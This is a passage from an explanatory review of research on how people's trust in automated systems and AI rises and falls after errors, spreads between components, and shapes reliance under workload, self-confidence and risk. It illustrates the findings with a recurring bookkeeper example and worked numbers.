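Yu and colleagues also propose an accuracy threshold, somewhere between 70 and 80%, below which a system can't keep its users' trust. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, a success adds about 1.6 points of trust and a failure removes 4.3, so gains and losses cancel out at a similar level, 73% accuracy. But anyone who learns gradually loses trust whenever a system does worse than they expected. The threshold may therefore only reflect what these participants expected at the start, and people who expected less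 might gain trust in a system that is right 60% of the time.

### Do the effects of a bad start last?

Varying only the beginning is a cleaner way to test first impressions. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers’ Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 students videos of an automated car. For half of them, the car handled the first ten situations safely, and for the others it failed in all ten. Everyone then watched 20 more videos in which the car was right 95, 80 or 70% of the time. Each person came back for two more sessions to see the other two levels of accuracy, always after the same kind of start.

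Stated trust recovered quickly after failures. On a seven-point scale, people who had just seen ten failures rated their trust in the car at 1.6 on average before the 70% series and 3.3 after its first video. Their ratings settled by about the fourth video, while those of people who had seen ten successes settled by the second. Over the 20 videos, the two groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly.

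Before each outcome, participants said whether they would take over from the car, and afterwards whether they would change that decision. Those who had seen ten failures changed their decisions more often, and their first decisions matched the car's actual performance less often. The car's accuracy had no significant effect on either measure. What participants saw first therefore still affected their decisions after it seemed to have stopped affecting their stated trust.

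The way Ayoub and colleagues measured trust explains some of this contrast. Their six questions were about the situation in the latest video, including whether it was risky and whether the car had reacted well, so a participant could rate a safe overtaking manoeuvre highly and still doubt the car in general. The two groups did differ on the one item that was directly about trusting the automation. The measure of behaviour is also imperfect. A decision counted as a match only if the participant correctly predicted whether the car would fail, so someone who never took over from a 95% accurate car would score a match almost every time.

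In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied when an AI classifier made a single error. Their 364 participants each watched the AI classify 14 images while playing either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. The AI wrongly flagged one harmless image at the beginning, at the end, at a random point or not at all. Trust depended on the timing and severity of the error as well as on accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could make its AI seem more trustworthy by making sessions end with correct results.

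Participants rated their trust only once, after the last image. If a person's trust moves a fixed 20% of the way toward each new outcome, an error on the first of 14 images has lost about 95% of its effect by then, while an error on the last image still has its full effect. Ordinary lag would therefore give late errors a greater effect, which researchers often call recency bias. This difference would suggest a real order effect only if it persisted after many more images.

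Greater damage from early errors would be more informative, because a fixed-rate learner never gives an early error more weight than a late one. Freel and colleagues describe conflicting findings from experiments with robots. In one experiment, a failure at the end of a task damaged trust more than an earlier failure. In another, by Rossi and colleagues, severe errors did more damage when they came at the beginning. Plain lag could explain the first finding but not the second.

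### Does a good start protect trust or make the first error worse?

Some evidence suggests that early success protects trust. Ayoub and colleagues cite a driving study by Schwarz and colleagues in which some people completed a first drive without a takeover request. Their trust did not fall when they received one on the second drive. But Ayoub and colleagues also cite Hergeth and colleagues, who found that the first takeover request strongly reduced trust, but that trust rose again as people experienced more requests.

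People may lose so much trust after a first error because they expect automation to be perfect. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students search photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err.

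Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named a related finding "algorithm aversion". In five studies, people chose whether their pay should depend on the forecasts of an algorithm or a person. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform the person. They also lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who made the same mistake. Losing some confidence after an error is reasonable, especially for someone who expected perfection, but it can cost people money if they then choose a forecaster who makes larger errors.

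The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because people can hold the same high expectation for different reasons. Suppose two people expect a program to be right 95% of the time. One has only read the advertising, and her expectation carries as much weight as four results. The other has used the program for months, and hers carries as much weight as 100. If both count every result equally, one error lowers the first person's expectation by 19 points and the second person's by less than one. If the first person had expected only 70%, held with the same weight, hers would have dropped by 14 points. In this example, the size of the drop depends much more on how firmly people hold an expectation than on how high it is.

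A good start gives no such protection to someone who thinks a program either works perfectly or has something wrong with it. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that it never errs, and that otherwise it is right 70% of the time. Overall, she expects it to be right 97% of the time. A single error proves that it isn't perfect, so her expectation falls to 70%. If the program first succeeds 100 times, her expectation rises to almost 100%, but one error still lowers it to 70%, a slightly larger drop than if the error had come first.

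A good start should therefore protect trust when people have seen many results and already expect occasional mistakes. The first error should reduce trust most when they expect perfection, whether because of advertising or a long spell without faults. Telling people beforehand that a system can fail may lead them to expect occasional mistakes instead of perfection, which could be why the explanation helped Dzindolet's students.

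However, expecting perfection doesn't explain every strong reaction to failure. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants knew that their aid was imperfect, but its failures still changed their trust about three times as much as its successes did.

### Errors on easy tasks

Errors seem to damage trust especially when people could easily have done the task themselves. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an aid for detecting targets. The aid made mistakes on easy trials for some people and only on difficult trials for others. People who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall.

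One reason may be that people notice more of the errors on easy tasks. If nobody tells the bookkeeper which answers are right, she will catch nearly all of the program's mistakes on claims she finds very easy. On claims where her own judgment is right only 60% of the time, she will miss about four mistakes in ten and also question many of the program's correct answers. A program that fails on easy claims can therefore look much worse to her than one that makes as many mistakes on hard claims.

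People may also infer too much from a program's mistake on an easy task. A trainee who files a train ticket under office equipment probably can't handle foreign sales tax either, because people usually learn the easy cases first. But a program may have learned the two tasks separately, so failure at one is weak evidence about the other. If the bookkeeper stops trusting the program with sales tax because it misfiled a train ticket, her trust has low functional specificity, and she loses help where she needs it most. A year of good results may not prevent this if she takes the mistake as proof that the program doesn't understand the basics.

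*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* offers only weak support for an extra penalty of this kind. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when participants had first chosen correctly and by 4.2 when they had not. Participants learned whether their final answer was right, so they could tell in both cases that the advice was wrong, and the gap can't be due to their noticing more errors in one case than in the other. But in the first case the advice had also led them to give up a correct answer, while in the second they would have been wrong anyway. The extra 0.8 points could be a penalty for failing at something the participant could do, or for causing harm. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare errors on easy tasks with errors on hard tasks that were noticed equally often and did the same harm.

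## Does experience with one system carry over to another?

When the bookkeeper's program starts misfiling claims, she may lose trust only in its sorting. She may also start to doubt its date reader, or even the payroll software she bought from another company. If she loses trust only in the faulty function, researchers call this component-specific trust, the highest degree of functional specificity. If she also loses trust in the program's other functions, they call it system-wide trust.

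### How far distrust spread in a milk plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that distrust spread only to a limited extent. In their two experiments, operators supervised a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, which *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes. A pump moved raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees counted as output, hotter milk burned and was wasted, and a three-way valve returned cooler milk to the vat. Operators adjusted the heating by hand but could leave the pump on automatic.

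The pump delivered exactly the flow it was set to, was off by a constant amount, or varied at random. Its display was accurate, off by a constant amount, or randomly wrong. Combining the three kinds of control with the three kinds of display gave nine versions of the plant.

Operators who distrusted one function of an automatic component also trusted another function of the same component less. But they did not lose trust in an independent component of the same plant, or in other systems.

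If the two functions were the pump's control and its display, it is easy to see why distrust spread between them. If an operator asks for 50 litres per second and the display shows 55, either the pump is delivering too much or the display is wrong, and she can't tell which from this reading alone. It is reasonable for her to trust both a little less until she finds out. When Jieun Lee later repeated the experiment with 12 people, nine noticed that something was wrong but couldn't tell control errors from display errors.

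Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Harm can add to the loss, as it did in the image-recognition experiment when bad advice led people from a correct answer to a wrong one. Operators used automation they trusted and monitored it less, and they worked by hand when they distrusted it.

Trust changed little with experience, with a few exceptions. According to Jieun Lee, trust grew over repeated runs when the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not when its error was random. Operators can learn to compensate for a constant error, as in the juice plant.

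Steady trust is weak evidence of inertia here, because each version of the pump kept the same kind of fault from run to run.

### What the replication disagreed about

Muir and Moray had also asked which beliefs about the pump best predicted trust in it. The best predictor was faith at first, then dependability and finally predictability. They had expected predictability to matter most at first, as psychologists had proposed for trust between people.

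In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure from *Trust in automation. Part II* and found that dependability was the best predictor throughout. FORRT, an open-science project that keeps an online atlas of replications, therefore lists the replication as failed.

The disagreement may be due more to the questionnaire than to trust itself. The researchers measured dependability by asking how far people could count on the pump to do its job, and overall trust by asking how far people trusted the pump. These are nearly the same question, so unsurprisingly, in Jieun Lee's thesis, dependability explained between 86 and 92% of the variance in trust at four points in the experiment. Faith, which concerned how the pump would cope with other conditions in future, explained between 26 and 69%.

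The sample was also very small. All 12 participants were male students in Japan. Three were excluded from the analysis because they let the vat run empty, so each of these percentages comes from nine people.

The replication's questionnaire covered only the pump, because Muir and Moray had found no significant effect for the three-way valve, so it didn't test how far distrust spreads through a plant. A randomly wrong display lowered overall trust in the pump to 75 out of 100, from 83 with an accurate display. But neither kind of error had a significant effect when participants rated the pump's control and display separately.

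Participants ran the pump on automatic about 12% of the time in the original study and 64% in the replication. Jieun Lee suggests that automation has become more familiar since the 1980s, or that the students found manual control hard and lacked confidence in it. The new plant also ran on different software and probably with different starting values. Three of the nine students never used automatic control and three always used it, so replacing a few of them could have changed the average considerably.

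### One unreliable aid among several

Distrust spread further in experiments where people used several similar aids at once. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges, each with its own automated aid, while tracking a moving target during a simulated drone flight. The aids were 100, 85 or 75% reliable. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), an unreliable aid reduced people's trust in a reliable one beside it.

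With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system. Later experiments used four gauges and then eight, with only one unreliable aid among the eight, and distrust still spread. In the experiment with eight, false alarms spread more distrust than missed faults did, possibly because people notice a false alarm but may never learn of a fault the aid missed.

If people judge every aid by the group's average reliability, one unreliable aid should lower their trust in the others less as the number of aids grows. Suppose one aid is 70% reliable and the others are perfect. The average is 85% with two aids, 92.5% with four and about 96% with eight, so people would underrate a perfect aid by 15 points with two aids but only about 4 with eight. If trust in the seven perfect aids fell by much more than 4 points, averaging could not be the reason.

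Researchers have tried to stop distrust of one aid from spreading to others by making the aids easier to tell apart. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) describe two attempts in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*. Walliser and colleagues gave people feedback on how well each component performed. This helped people distinguish the components, but one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the others. Kluck and colleagues gave four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes, but distrust spread just as it did among drones that looked alike.

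Lopez and colleagues suggest two other conditions that may make trust in one aid more likely to affect trust in others. Many of these experiments put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, which may leave little attention for judging each aid separately. Most were also short, while three of the few studies that found component-specific trust, including Lee and Moray's juice plant study, took place over several days.

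Another difference is that the gauges all had the same kind of aid, while the pump and valve in Muir and Moray's plant did different jobs. If one of eight apparently identical aids fails, users would naturally suspect that the other seven have the same weakness. Changing a drone's appearance doesn't remove that suspicion. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to vary the similarity of the aids, the workload and the length of the experiment separately.

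### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, using sliders or a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for all four rooms, while the others had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice.

All four rooms worked perfectly for 12 trials. In the next 48 trials, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time. Students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each of these two blocks. The table shows the average for the other three rooms.

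| | Trust before the fault | Trust after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice, other rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices, other rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, students lost trust only in the living-room lights, whereas with one voice they also gained trust in the other rooms. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a fault in one room coincided with changes in trust in all the rooms. This is the opposite of what happened with the gauges, where a bad aid lowered trust in the good ones.

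One explanation is that the three rooms that always worked may have looked better in contrast to the living room, which often failed. Another is that students were still learning how reliable the assistants were. They used the assistants for only about a third of the first 12 trials, and the assistants reported results only when used, so students had heard about roughly four successes per room and may reasonably have been unsure. By the end of the experiment they had heard about many more, so we would expect their trust in the working rooms to rise even if nothing had gone wrong in the living room.

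On this view, it is puzzling that trust didn't rise in the group with four voices. Lopez and colleagues rule out differences in experience as the explanation because the number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the assistants. But a real effect may not reach significance in a group of this size. In the second block, students with one voice used the assistants in the working rooms on 51% of trials, compared with 35% for students with four. That comes to about 24 reported successes per room for students with one voice and 17 for students with four.

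Trust was also more functionally specific with the single voice. Students who heard it trusted the working rooms 44 points more than the living room, while those who heard four voices trusted them only 18 points more. The actual difference in reliability was 40 points. The trust and reliability scales aren't strictly comparable, but separate voices clearly did not help these students distinguish good components from bad ones. They may only have kept a fault in one room from affecting how students rated the rest.

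### When should distrust spread?

A fault in one component is evidence about another if the same cause could affect both. Two online surveys by Rice and colleagues illustrate this. In one, 94 people rated their trust in a plane's oxygen masks and four other devices, such as the landing gear, some after imagining a flight on which the masks dropped by mistake. In the other, 120 different people rated their trust in a rental car's low-fuel light and four other devices, such as the brakes, some after imagining that the light came on when the tank was almost full. People who had imagined a failure gave lower ratings overall than people who had not.

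A fault in one device can be evidence about another, though Rice and colleagues describe the devices that hadn't failed as unrelated to the one that had. In a rental car, for example, the same company maintains the fuel light and the brakes. Suppose 5% of rental cars are badly maintained, and that any given device is faulty in 20% of those cars and in 1% of the rest. A faulty fuel light then raises the chance that the car is badly maintained from 5% to 51%, and the chance that the brakes are faulty from 2% to 11%, so it is reasonable to trust the brakes less after finding that the fuel light is faulty.

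The surveys are weaker evidence about who is most prone to this. People who said they felt more negative when automation fails seemed to lose more trust in the other devices, while age, gender and income made no significant difference. However, the researchers measured lost trust by comparing each person's ratings with the average ratings of people who had imagined no failure, so someone who had never trusted landing gear would appear to have lost trust in it.

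An AI system's name and interface are a poor guide to which successes and failures share a cause. Two chatbots from different companies may run on the same model, so an error by one can be good evidence about the other. The same can be true of successive versions of one system. A single chatbot may also be excellent at correcting grammar but poor at tax law, so someone who treats all its answers alike could come to trust its tax advice too much after a run of good corrections. The experiments with pumps, gauges and lights suggest that such mistakes are possible, but don't show how often chatbot users make them.

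### Mistakes and misconduct

In the cases so far, distrust spread because a machine did its job badly. People can also distrust a system because they think it or the company behind it did something morally wrong. Muir's theory of trust in machines, as Jieun Lee summarises it, includes both kinds of judgment. It borrows the sociologist Bernard Barber's distinction between technical competence and fiduciary responsibility, which is the expectation that others will put their duty to us ahead of their own interests.

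The milk plant experiments could test only competence. The questionnaire included "responsibility", but it asked whether the pump did the task it was designed for and kept the vat at the right level. In the replication, responsibility ratings predicted trust better than competence ratings did in eight of the nine versions of the plant, but this does not show that the students were judging the pump's morals.

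A user's judgments about a program's accuracy and its provider's conduct can carry over to different products. If the bookkeeper learns that her program's provider has been selling her clients' data, she may still expect the program to sort 95 out of 100 claims correctly, but stop using everything the provider makes. That is reasonable if she thinks the same managers decide what happens to the data in every product. She may also conclude that all AI companies are dishonest, which is a much larger inference. Researchers would need to ask about accuracy and conduct separately, because asking only how much she trusted each product wouldn't show whether she expected more errors or objected to the company's behavior.

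### Years of experience in a signalling centre

Most people in these experiments were novices who used a system for a few hours at most. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 British railway signallers who had each used Automatic Route Setting for at least five years. This system uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which late train goes first. It doesn't show in advance which route it will choose, so signallers rely on experience to know when to step in.

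Signallers can usually override part of the system without switching it all off. They can disable it on one section of track, or set a route before it does, and leave it to run everything else, so reliance can be specific to one place and one moment. Balfe and colleagues treat these interventions as disuse, but as we use the term, they are disuse only if the system would have done as well without them.

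The researchers watched the signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes and recorded their activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. But time spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19%, and monitoring from 16 to 73%. Even after years with the same system, signallers used it in very different ways, including at the same workstation at the same time of day, when traffic was nearly identical.

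Some of this variation was from day to day in the same person. Balfe and colleagues happened to observe three signallers twice. One behaved almost identically both times, while another intervened far more in one session, although the workstation was reportedly running smoothly on both days.

Signallers who intervened less than others at the same workstation reported more trust in the system. They were also more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. With 19 statements and three kinds of activity, Balfe and colleagues made 57 comparisons between high and low groups. They found nine significant differences, where about three would be expected by chance, so the pattern is probably not all luck. However, people tend to answer related statements similarly, and the groups contained only five to eight people.

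We can't tell from one questionnaire what caused what. Signallers who understand the system may trust it more and see less need to step in, or those who leave it alone may come to understand it by seeing more of what it does by itself.

Unlike Muir and Moray, Balfe and colleagues found no link between trust and monitoring. The groups may have been too small to show one, but the job may also weaken the link. None of the signallers left their workstation for as long as three minutes, whatever they thought of the automation. People in safety-critical jobs may keep watching a system because it is their duty, so monitoring may be a poor measure of how much they trust it.

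## How do workload, self-confidence and perceived risk change reliance?

A sense of duty can lead railway signallers to keep watching a system they trust, and other influences can also make people act differently from what their trust would suggest. The bookkeeper might give her claims to the program because she is busy, keep them because she is confident in her own sorting, or take them back because an auditor is coming.

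### How closely does use follow trust?

People who trust automation more tend to use it only slightly more. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, a doctoral thesis from 2023, collects 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or followed its advice. They average 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in use. The lowest, −0.23, comes from 18 people in Lee and Moray's juice plant study. The highest, 0.71, comes from only six people in Muir and Moray's milk plant study, so it could easily be due to chance.

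These correlations compare different people, so they don't show that trust has little effect on each person's choices. Suppose one operator rates her trust in a controller at 80 out of 100 and her confidence in her own skill at 90, so she works by hand. Another rates her trust at 60 and her self-confidence at 50, so she uses the controller. Trust affects both choices because each operator weighs it against her self-confidence, even though the operator with less trust is the one who uses the controller.

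The thesis also found that trust and use consistently rose together when researchers made automation more reliable. This may be why so many researchers treat use as a measure of trust. One is more likely to change without the other when the automation stays the same and the person's circumstances change.

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this with 17 US Army aviators. In four simulated flights of about five minutes each, they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor a system and handle communications, all at once. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped too low. The automation was 70% reliable on two flights and 90% reliable on the other two.

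The kind of task predicted how much the aviators used automation, but their general propensity to trust automation and their trust ratings after each flight did not. Without a prompt, they handed over resource management on 59 of the 68 flights and tracking on 51, but communications on only 25 and system monitoring on 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they didn't.

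This is weaker evidence of a gap between trust and use than it looks. With a single rating from each of 17 people, a correlation between trust and use would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. The aviators also gave one set of trust ratings for automation that did four jobs. They may have trusted it more with tracking than with communications, in which case trust would explain some of the apparent effect of the task.

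### Why do busy people delegate?

A task can get harder without changing what people do, as long as they have mental capacity to spare.

It also matters which task gets harder. If the bookkeeper's claims start to include foreign receipts, she may become less confident in her own sorting, and perhaps in the program's too. If her phone keeps ringing instead, she has no reason to change her confidence in either. But sorting by hand now takes time she needs for calls, so the program becomes more attractive.

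Three experiments in the thesis suggest that people's use of automation depends partly on how difficult their work feels. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse under a lower or a higher workload. The difference didn't affect how much they used the automation, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In the second, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest level and the hardest. The third used the same task to compare actual with perceived difficulty, and perceived workload influenced use of the automation.

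Labelling a task as difficult can have a similar effect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people searched for objects in pictures and could use an automated aid. They used the aid more when the researchers had labelled the search as difficult, whether or not it was. The label itself didn't take up any attention, so people must have been responding to what they expected of the task or of themselves.

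Busy people may also use automation they don't trust. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, cite research in which people who reported low trust still overused poor automation when their workload was high. They also cite the opposite case, in which people reported high trust but chose to work by hand.

Drnec and colleagues describe the first case as misuse, but whether it is a mistake depends on what the person would have to neglect to do the task by hand. If the bookkeeper's program sorts 60 of every 100 claims correctly and she sorts 85, sorting by hand prevents 25 errors. That may not be worth an afternoon if it is her last chance to file the company's tax return.

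### Does delegating lighten the load?

Automation can free attention for other work, at least at first. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 people track a target, watch four gauges and manage fuel in a simulated cockpit. People tracked the target better and responded to the gauges faster when software took over one of their other tasks. These gains mostly shrank with practice, so people who have become good at the work have less to gain from handing it over, even if they trust the automation as much as before.

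The aviators performed better when they used automation more, but they didn't report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the tasks they had handed over. Alternatively, they may have used the automation most when they were busiest. If it then brought their workload down to its usual level, use and workload would seem unrelated even though the automation had helped.

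Advice can add work, because people have to read it and decide whether to follow it. Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to judge whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Sometimes the students worked alone, and sometimes an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time suggested an answer. With the better aid, they were about 15 milliseconds slower on easy shapes than when working alone, and about equally fast on difficult ones. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the aid saved time.

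Zhang and colleagues excluded four students from the analysis for being wrong more than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid gave bad advice. They took this as a sign that the students weren't engaged. But there were only two possible answers, so these students had followed the bad advice more often than not. Excluding them removed some of the people who relied on the aid most, and may have made reliance on difficult tasks look lower than it was.

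### What do busy people fail to notice?

Workload also leaves less attention for noticing that automation has failed. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking and fuel management themselves while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people and alternated between a high and a low share every ten minutes for others.

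After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures. People with no other task detected failures very well in both conditions, so the failures were easy enough to see.

The 1992 report describes what seems to be an early version of the experiment, with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The automation caught 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability, which left two or seven for the person. People whose automation varied in reliability soon detected more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation had constant reliability kept missing many of them. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but didn't catch up with the other group.

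Overtrust doesn't fully explain these results. If people had neglected the gauges because they trusted the automation, those who always had the less reliable version should have watched more closely and missed less. But Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the constant-high and constant-low reliability groups, though both were small. They had also told participants to focus on tracking and fuel management while supervising the automation, so the instructions may have caused some of the neglect.

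Other experiments suggest that busy people look at automation less even if they don't trust it more. According to *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, Zhang and Yang (2017) found that a higher workload made people spend less time looking at an automated task but didn't change their trust in it or their reliance on its advice. Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found that people both looked at the automated task less and trusted it less as their workload rose.

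These findings count against a suggestion in the same thesis that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. In the eye-movement studies the thesis reviews, people who trusted automation more looked at it less (average correlation −0.31), but this may hold only when people are about equally busy.

Missed failures can also keep trust too high. Suppose the bookkeeper's faulty program gets 40 of every 100 claims wrong, and she only has time to skim the results. If she notices a third of the errors, she sees about 13 and concludes that the program gets 87 claims right. She gets 85 right by hand, so she keeps using the program. She could go on overrating it for as long as she is busy, even if she fully adjusted her trust to every error she saw.

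If she instead checked a third of the claims thoroughly, she would also find about 13 errors, but among only 33 claims, so she would see that the program's accuracy had fallen to 60%.

Workload therefore encourages people to use a failing system in two ways, which we can tell apart by asking how well they expect it to perform. If the bookkeeper says she expects 60 correct claims and still uses the program, she is accepting the errors to save time, and might stop using it as soon as she is given more time. If she says 87, she has missed most of the errors, so even with more time she would first have to discover that the program had got worse.

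### How does self-confidence change reliance?

People decide whether they need help by judging their own ability, and they can misjudge it. The thesis cites Victor Riley, who reported in 1995 that how accurately people did a task by hand was not correlated with how much they used automation for it. Their self-confidence did influence use, but it poorly reflected their competence.

Someone who overrates her own skill may therefore reject automation that would help her, even if she judges the automation correctly. It isn't clear when people are most likely to overrate themselves. According to the thesis, they are overconfident especially in difficult tasks, while Zhang and colleagues say they overestimate themselves especially when tasks seem easy.

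Familiar surroundings can also make people rely more on themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Kantowitz and colleagues in which people were more likely to disregard automated advice when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, particularly in familiar settings. For example, a driver who trusts her navigation system equally everywhere may ignore it in her home town, where she is more confident of finding her own way, but follow it in a city she has never visited.

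De Vries and colleagues found that the difference between people's trust in a system and their self-confidence strongly predicted whether they gave it control. People also seemed to favour their own abilities over the system's. The experiments in the thesis support the first finding, since people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more.

Past experience can change self-confidence as well as trust. The thesis cites a study by Moray and colleagues (2000) in which operators were more confident in their own performance if they had done the task by hand before using the automation, so we would expect them to use the automation less. But in another study it cites, by de Vries and colleagues (2003), trust exceeded self-confidence by a smaller margin when people had started with the automation, which suggests that these people would use it less. The thesis presents the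 findings as similar, but they seem to point in opposite directions unless the order of the tasks also affected people's trust.

Practice at doing a task by hand could delay a return to automation even if trust recovers at the usual pace. In the first section's example, the bookkeeper gets 85 claims right by hand and goes back to the repaired program in the sixth week, when her trust passes 85. If months of sorting by hand had raised her accuracy to 90, and she knew it, she would not go back until the ninth week.

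### A riskier drive

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) used a driving simulator to measure how risk affects both trust and reliance. The car had conditional automation, which lets drivers do other things while the car drives itself. Drivers still have to take over when the car signals them to, and notice if it fails.

The 40 participants, 16 women and 24 men aged 19 to 52, had held a driving licence for more than three years but had little or no experience of automated driving. Each made three drives of about 15 minutes on the same 33-kilometre stretch of motorway. They could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove.

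On the first drive, the weather was sunny and the automation worked reliably. On the second, it rained heavily, visibility was poor, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. Ebinger and colleagues told participants that half of their payment depended on how well they drove, though everyone received the full amount.

Eight times during each drive, participants rated how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The simulator recorded how often they switched the automation off, and eye-tracking glasses recorded how much they looked at the video instead of the driving.

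| Average | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times drivers took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Drivers trusted the car less on the riskier drive, took over more often and paid more attention to the road. All three differences were statistically significant. Trust and reliance both fell, so these results don't show that risk can change reliance without also changing trust.

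They also don't show how much of the change was due to risk. A car that swerves towards the lane marking is more dangerous than one that stays in the middle, but it is also driving worse. Drivers would have had reason to trust it less even in sunshine with no money at stake. Drivers may also have taken over mainly in response to the four swerves. A clearer test would change the weather or the payment while the car drove equally well.

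Every participant completed the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have made their effect harder to find, because people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. That is reasonable, but they had also told participants that each drive used a different version of the system, so someone who trusted the car less on the second drive may have thought the second version was worse.

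### What happened after the car failed?

On the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. These failures came near the beginning for half of the participants and near the end for the other half. Ebinger and colleagues looked at the drivers who had the early failures to see how they recovered.

These drivers' trust fell after the first failure. It was already rising again ten seconds after the second failure ended, and kept rising over the next two ratings. Drivers also watched the road more after the first failure and then less again, but the decrease seemed to take no longer than the initial increase. By the end of the drive, they watched the road about as much as they had at the start.

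This could mean people rely on a system again before they fully trust it. The comparison is rough, though, because Ebinger and colleagues timed the trust ratings around the failures but averaged the eye movements over whole minutes. They say their data can't show whether trust and monitoring recovered differently.

The timing of the failures did not significantly affect how much trust drivers lost. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one. But with 20 people in each group, the data are also compatible with trust falling about 12 percentage points more after an early failure than after a late one, or about 19 points less.

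Ebinger and colleagues also explain why an earlier study may have found that early failures damage trust more than late ones. Its researchers added up all the trust ratings from each session. The total includes many ratings from the recovery period after an early failure but few after a late one, because the session ends soon afterwards. The totals could therefore differ even if both failures reduced trust by the same amount and trust recovered equally fast.

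### When does risk raise reliance?

Other experiments on risk have had mixed results. Ebinger and colleagues mention a decision task in which people followed automated suggestions less when wrong decisions had worse consequences. In a desk-based driving game, people took over more often when the scenes were more extreme, with burning cars and corpses on the road. But in another experiment, people followed navigation advice as much in risky situations as in safer ones. In a fourth experiment, people's trust in a decision aid did not match how much they checked its work.

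Drnec and colleagues report the opposite, that people are more inclined to accept an automated system's output, and to monitor the system too little, when their workload is high and the consequences are serious.

Some of this disagreement may come from what "risk" means in each experiment. A situation can be risky because the system is more likely to make a mistake, because the person is, or because mistakes do more harm. The first two can have opposite effects on reliance. Suppose a driver expects the following numbers of dangerous mistakes in 10,000 kilometres:

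| Conditions | Mistakes by the car | Mistakes by the driver | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 2 | 2 | either |
| Heavy rain that blinds the car's cameras | 10 | 5 | driving herself |
| Fog that the car's radar can see through | 4 | 20 | the car |

The journey is more dangerous in rain or fog than in clear weather. In the rain, the driver should take over because the car is more likely to cause an accident than she is. In the fog, she should let the car drive because she would be in more danger driving herself. She trusts the car less in fog than in clear weather because she expects it to make twice as many mistakes, but she has more reason to rely on it.

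More harmful mistakes affect the choice differently, because the harm is greater whoever makes them. If every accident became ten times as bad, the safer choice would stay the same. But people don't choose only by safety. They also use automation to save time and effort, which matters less when mistakes are expensive. Someone who weighs the two will use a system if:

(system's expected errors − own expected errors) × cost of an error < value of the time saved

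Suppose the bookkeeper expects the program to get 80 of 100 claims right, and gets 85 right herself. Using the program would add five errors but save her £20 worth of time. If an error costs £2 to correct, the five extra errors cost £10 and she uses the program. If an approaching audit raises the cost of an error to £10, the extra errors cost £50 and she sorts by hand, even though her trust in the program is still 80 out of 100.

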